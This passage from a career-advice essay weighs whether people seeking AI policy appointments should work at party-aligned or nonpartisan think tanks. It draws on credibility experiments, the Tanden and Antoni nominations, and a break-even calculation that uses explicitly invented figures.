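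The basic advice for people who are seriously considering a policy career and would work for Republicans is not to donate at all. The exception is people who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and don't want a Democratic appointment, who can give to Republicans only. This advice probably reflects who was in power in 2025. A Democratic personnel office in 2029 might well hold Republican donations against an applicant.

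The scores are rough guesses. The author has a technical background and spoke to about seven policy people, some of whom also reviewed the draft. More than once, one reviewer thought a threshold was too high and another thought it was too low. The author calls the system "kind of silly", partly because some of the factors multiply in reality. It also has no entry for a job at a Democratic think tank, so readers can't use it to estimate the downside of two years at CAP.

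The author doesn't think everyone should stay neutral. If everyone who understood AI safety refused to donate, the politicians who champion it would get no help. The author is also sceptical of people who insist on neutrality but have no plans to enter government.

### Can work with the other side make up for it?

People who favour nonpartisan think tanks answer the objection about Republican distrust by arguing that a link to AI safety, or a few years at RAND under Biden, is a weak signal that an analyst can outweigh by working visibly with Republicans. The points system partly supports them. Connections in Republican circles and a good understanding of Republican culture together add three points, enough to cancel the whole deduction for AI safety but not the one for giving $1,000 to Harris. Giving Republicans five times as much afterwards recovers only one point. But these numbers come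 from the same few conversations, so they show only that some practitioners find the argument plausible.

In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss gives an example of persuasion across party lines from his time at the Center for Global Development, a nonpartisan think tank. He and a colleague wanted the government to create an agency to finance investment in poor countries. They took the idea first to Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who told them it was terrible. They came back with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation his aide was suggesting improvements. The proposal became the blueprint for the US International Development Finance Corporation.

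This shows that a nonpartisan analyst can win over a sceptical Republican by being patient and willing to change the plan. It is a poor test of whether someone can overcome a political label, because Moss had served in George W. Bush's State Department and Corker had no reason to take him for a Democrat. Moss also wanted a policy from Corker, not a job. A better test would be someone with a Democratic or AI safety background who worked with Republicans for some years and then received an appointment from them, but no such person appears in the guides.

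Burns comes closest. Commerce chose him despite his background, presumably for his expertise, but the White House overruled the choice. Expertise may be enough for an agency that needs technical help, but not for presidential staff checking for loyalty. If so, work with Republicans is more likely to make up for a weak signal in agency and congressional jobs than in political appointments.

Moss's account also suggests what kind of work would help. He says most of his influential writing consists of one- or two-page memos for a single official, which he never publishes. Vetters, hostile or friendly, won't find these memos, but the officials who received them can vouch for the analyst. Since personnel teams pay so much attention to who recommends a candidate, a Republican aide who has relied on an analyst's memos and will say so on the phone may help the analyst more than a published report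 would.

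## What a party label costs later, and when the cost is worth paying

A party label can harm an analyst in several ways. An official may believe a report less because of the name on it, a senator may oppose a nominee, and an employer may turn down a job applicant. The evidence is good for reports, thin for nominees, and very thin for hiring, which matters most to someone choosing a first job.

### Reports

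Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked policy analysts in the British Columbia government to read research summaries on the minimum wage and income tax and rate each summary's credibility on a four-point scale. For half of the analysts, he swapped the named authors but left the text unchanged.

Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* describes two results from an experiment in which analysts rated studies under different authors' names. Under its own name, a study by the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, got the lowest average rating of the minimum wage texts. When analysts thought University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. When a study by Toronto economists appeared under the name of a left-of-centre think tank, the odds fell by 68%. Changes in odds sound bigger than they are, but these are still large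 effects for a change of name. If half the readers would otherwise have given a higher rating, a 300% rise in the odds takes that share to 80%, and a 68% fall takes it to about 24%.

*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) repeated the experiment in three more provinces with a larger sample and found the same result. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports a total of 701 analysts in four provinces, apparently for both studies combined. The neutral source was a university, so we don't know how a Canadian think tank like RAND would have done. Analysts trusted think tanks in general less than academics, and trusted sources they saw as ideological much less. CSET might do well with such readers because its reports can carry Georgetown's name.

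In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) measured what local politicians in Spain did, whereas the Canadian analysts only gave opinions. They divided 5,678 municipalities into six groups and emailed the mayors and tourism councillors in five of them. All five groups were advised to add photographs and details of festivals and landmarks to their town's Wikipedia page, because an earlier trial had found that such edits raised overnight stays by 9%. Politicians in one group received the evidence from a think tank on their own side of politics, those in another from a think tank on the opposite side, and those in a third from a London School of Economics professor with no obvious party. The other two emailed groups received newspaper articles.

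In the control group, which got no email, 2.55% of towns made a recommended edit between May and December 2022. Emails from a friendly think tank raised this by 1.68 percentage points, or 66%, which is about 16 extra towns in a group of roughly 950. Emails from an opposing think tank raised it by only 0.19 points, which could easily be chance. Those from the professor raised it by 0.94 points, but the trial was too small to tell whether this differed from zero or from the friendly think tank's effect.

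These estimates are less favourable to aligned think tanks than the 66% suggests. If the towns were split evenly between left and right, a think tank on one side would add 1.68 points in half of them and 0.19 in the rest, for an average of 0.94, the same as the neutral professor. The estimates are so uncertain that the exact match is luck, but an aligned think tank could plausibly lose about as much with the other side as it gains with its own.

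Officials opened the full briefing equally often regardless of who sent it, so opposing think tanks did not fail because officials refused to read them. In a follow-up survey of 1,600 local policymakers, García-Hombrados and colleagues presented evidence that an appealing policy did harm. Policymakers changed their minds as much when the evidence came from a neutral source as when it came from a friendly one, and much less when it came from an opposing one. A neutral analyst may therefore convince both sides and still get fewer officials to act than a friendly think tank would.

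American voters responded most to nonpartisan research in an online survey of 1,443 people in February 2017, reported in Jacobsen's *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?* Participants chose between pairs of policies, such as a carbon tax and a biofuel standard. Most first read that a liberal, conservative or nonpartisan organisation had found one option more cost-effective. Without this information, 43% chose that option. Nonpartisan research raised the share by 12 points, liberal research by 6 and conservative research by 4. Partisan research had less effect largely because people ignored research from the other side. But Jacobsen told participants that the nonpartisan organisation was politically neutral. Real think tanks have to convince people of that, and some Republicans doubt that RAND is neutral.

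None of these experiments shows how the other party treats an analyst who has changed jobs. Someone hiring can interview the candidate and phone a former boss, so they don't have to guess at quality from the employer's name, as a reader who knows nothing else about the author must. Unlike a reader, they also want to know whether the candidate will be useful and loyal. A label could therefore matter less to an agency that needs an expert on chips, and more to a White House personnel office. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), a national survey experiment, found no significant sign that advocacy hurts scientists' credibility. This is mildly reassuring, but speaking up as a scientist is different from working for one party's think tank.

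### Nominees

Neera Tanden and E.J. Antoni came from aligned think tanks on opposite sides, and both nominations failed before the Senate could vote.

Tanden was running CAP when Joe Biden nominated her to head the Office of Management and Budget. The Senate was split 50–50, so if she lost one Democrat, she needed a Republican vote. Joe Manchin, a moderate Democrat, opposed her because of her "overtly partisan statements", and several moderate Republicans also came out against her. They all cited tweets in which she had attacked members of both parties. Republican senator Susan Collins also objected to her deleting hundreds of tweets before her hearing. Bernie Sanders, on the left, complained of "vicious attacks" on progressives. Tanden's withdrawal on 2 March 2021 was the first high-profile defeat for a Biden nominee, according to WHYY's *Budget nominee Tanden withdraws nomination amid opposition*.

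Antoni was Heritage's chief economist. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the monthly jobs figures, and chose Antoni as the replacement. The White House withdrew the nomination on 30 September. Collins and another moderate Republican, Lisa Murkowski, had reportedly declined to meet him (Holmes, Cancryn and Kaczynski, *White House withdraws Trump's controversial nominee to lead BLS*). The president's press secretary said Antoni "was not going to have the votes" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Pulls Antoni's Nomination for Head of BLS*, 2025).

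Antoni had bigger problems than his employer. CNN found a deleted Twitter account with sexually degrading attacks on Kamala Harris. In *White House withdraws E.J. Antoni nomination*, CBS News noted that he suggested suspending the monthly jobs report on the day of his nomination. The Dispatch's *What's Next for the Bureau of Labor Statistics?* reported that his dissertation was his only published economic scholarship. It also described video of him in the crowd outside the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though the White House said he was a bystander. Some of his harshest critics worked at conservative think tanks. In Axios' *Utterly unqualified* (2025), Stan Veuger of AEI said Antoni's errors all biased his findings in the same partisan direction.

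William Beach, Trump's first-term nominee for the same job, became commissioner despite having run Heritage's data centre. But he had also been chief economist of the Senate Budget Committee, and The Dispatch considers the Heritage of his day far less partisan. Tanden and Antoni both lost the support of moderates in their own party, partly because of their own social media posts. A junior analyst can avoid much of this risk by being careful online, though that may be harder at a think tank that expects its staff to join political fights in public.

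Neither of them lost their party's favour. Biden made Tanden a senior adviser and staff secretary, and later his domestic policy adviser (White House, 2023), none of which requires a Senate vote. She returned to run CAP in February 2025 (Davidson, 2025, *Neera Tanden to return to Center for American Progress*). Antoni stayed at Heritage and was still its chief economist in December 2026, according to his author page at The Federalist, *E.J. Antoni*.

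The post at the statistics bureau went to Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined it in 2015. Mutikani reported for Reuters that the Senate approved him by 51 to 47 in August 2026, but the vote covered dozens of other nominees, so the margin is weak evidence of his own support. Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner, is a better example of cross-party credibility. She had worked at the Census Bureau and the Treasury, and the Senate confirmed her by 86 to 8 in January 2024, with JD Vance and Marco Rubio in favour (Slow Boring's *A government-data skeptic with a history of economic errors*). Trump fired her despite that support when he disliked her numbers.

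### Hiring

In its 2026 career review of electoral politics, 80,000 Hours gives the strongest warning about hiring. It says political work "colours your public profile for life", because working for a Republican makes it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa. It adds that past political employers can affect hiring at some think tanks.

The review covers running for office and working on campaigns, where people openly try to beat the other party. A research job at Heritage or CAP is presumably a weaker sign of partisanship, though a job at one of their campaigning sister organisations may be nearly as strong. The review also has no data on how often a political past leads to rejection.

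It also describes a cost unrelated to employers. People who work inside a political coalition can gradually adopt its priorities, until they aim for the party's success and stop asking whether they could do more good elsewhere. The same could happen to someone who joined a party-aligned think tank because of AI.

The best evidence against the idea that a party label lasts for life would be people who left an aligned think tank and later served the other party, but they are hard to find. Beach comes closest, because his term as labour statistics commissioner ran into Biden's presidency. But Biden did not choose him, and commissioners serve four-year terms that often span administrations of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*).

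This lack of examples is only weak evidence that parties reject such people. Most people who have spent years at Heritage would not want to work for a Democratic president, and nobody knows how many have tried. Their own preferences might explain the lack of examples more than employers' views of them do.

### A break-even calculation

Readers can still work out how much a party label would have to hurt their later job prospects to outweigh better access to one party's appointments. The percentages below are invented, because nobody has counted how many people at either kind of think tank tried for a post and failed.

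Let *q* be the chance that the reader's party holds the White House. When it does, the reader's chance of an appointment is *a* from an aligned think tank and *n* from a nonpartisan one. When the other party holds it, the chance is *m* from a nonpartisan think tank and, for simplicity, zero from an aligned one. The aligned think tank gives the better overall chance if

*qa* > *qn* + (1 − *q*)*m*

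Suppose *q* is 50%, *a* is 10% and *n* is 6%. The aligned think tank then gives a 5% chance. The nonpartisan one gives the same chance if *m* is 4%, a lower chance if *m* is 2% (3% + 1% = 4%), and a higher chance if *m* is 5% (3% + 2.5% = 5.5%).

With these numbers, the nonpartisan think tank is the better choice only if the other party would appoint the reader more than two-thirds as readily as their own party would. That seems unlikely, since 80,000 Hours thinks appointees almost always need an affiliation with the party in the White House. For someone who wants only a political appointment, the aligned think tank looks better.

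But this result depends heavily on the gap between *a* and *n*, and the evidence for that gap is weak. If *a* were 7%, the nonpartisan think tank would be the better choice whenever *m* was above 1%. If *a* and *n* were equal, any chance with the other party would be enough. The gap also depends on the boss. A junior analyst at RAND whose director is likely to join the next administration may well have a higher *n* than the *a* of someone at CAP whose boss plans to stay.

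### If only the next presidential term matters

Some people expect AI to advance so fast that the term starting in January 2029 will matter far more than any later one. For them, the formula is the same, but *q* is a forecast of a single election. In the table, *a* is still 10% and *n* is still 6%.

| Chance that the reader's party wins (*q*) | Aligned think tank | Nonpartisan, *m* = 2% | Nonpartisan, *m* = 5% |
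|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 6% | 4.4% | 5.6% |

If *m* is 2%, the aligned think tank is the better choice whenever *q* is above about 33%. If *m* is 5%, *q* has to be above about 56%, and few people can be that confident two years before an election.

Short AI timelines mostly make a party-aligned think tank more attractive. A lifelong party label does less harm if the later decades of a career matter less, and an analyst has little time to earn trust in both parties before 2029. 80,000 Hours recommends electoral politics to people who expect transformative AI fairly soon, partly because newcomers can start contributing within months. Joining a party-aligned think tank now has a similar appeal, provided the newcomer can find a sponsor within two years.

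The drawback for someone who cares only about the 2029 term is that their access depends on one election. Over a longer career, someone whose party loses in 2028 can wait for 2032, much as Obama officials waited out Trump's first term. The risk of losing access matters less if other people with the same concerns are working with the other party, because someone who shares those concerns will then have access whoever wins.

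People who think even 2029 is too late don't need to estimate *q*, because Republicans hold the White House until then. For a Republican, *q* is 100%, and with the invented numbers the chance of an appointment is 10% from an aligned think tank and 6% from a nonpartisan one. For a Democrat, *q* is zero, so an aligned think tank offers no chance of an appointment before 2029.

### Civil service jobs and senior people

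The calculation leaves out the civil service, where an aligned think tank's contacts help much less. Suppose a reader would be equally happy with a civil service job, and that the chance of getting one, again using invented figures, is 20% from an aligned think tank and 22% from a nonpartisan one. With *m* at 2%, the totals become 25% for the aligned think tank and 26% for the nonpartisan one, so a small penalty in civil service hiring is enough to reverse the result. Someone who wants only a civil service job can ignore *a* and *n*.

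There is some reason to expect such a penalty. The government analysts in Doberstein's study distrusted research from sources they saw as ideological. If they felt the same about job applicants, having worked for a nonpartisan employer would help. However, political vetting could give Republican contacts some value until 2029, even for career jobs. The civil service can also lead to a high political post. Matsumoto was on leave from the statistics bureau, working for the White House Council of Economic Advisers, when Trump chose him to run the bureau.

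The choice of think tank probably matters less for people who are already senior. Officials know their record and can ask former colleagues about them, so the gap between *a* and *n* should shrink. Many also have a party label already. Tanden, for example, had worked in the Clinton and Obama administrations and on presidential campaigns, and a few years at Brookings would hardly have made her look neutral. Someone with that history gives up little by joining an aligned think tank. A senior technical expert with no party history has more to lose, because both parties might still want them.

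Senior people also have to consider Senate confirmation. In the original example with *m* at 2%, the aligned think tank led by 5% to 4%. If all those posts needed confirmation, and the Senate blocked a quarter of aligned nominees but no nonpartisan ones, the 5% would fall to 3.75% and the lead would disappear. A quarter is probably too high. When Tanden withdrew, the Senate had confirmed 11 of Biden's 23 cabinet-level nominees, most with strong support from both parties. But presidents also avoid nominating people they expect the Senate to reject, so the share of nominees blocked leaves out people whose party label kept them from being nominated.

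A senior person with a strong party label can often take a job that doesn't require Senate confirmation, as Tanden eventually did. In AI policy, the National Security Council's senior directors don't need to be confirmed, but the under secretary who oversees chip export controls does. Someone who hopes to be that under secretary has more reason to worry about a party label, and to be careful about what they post long before anyone nominates them.
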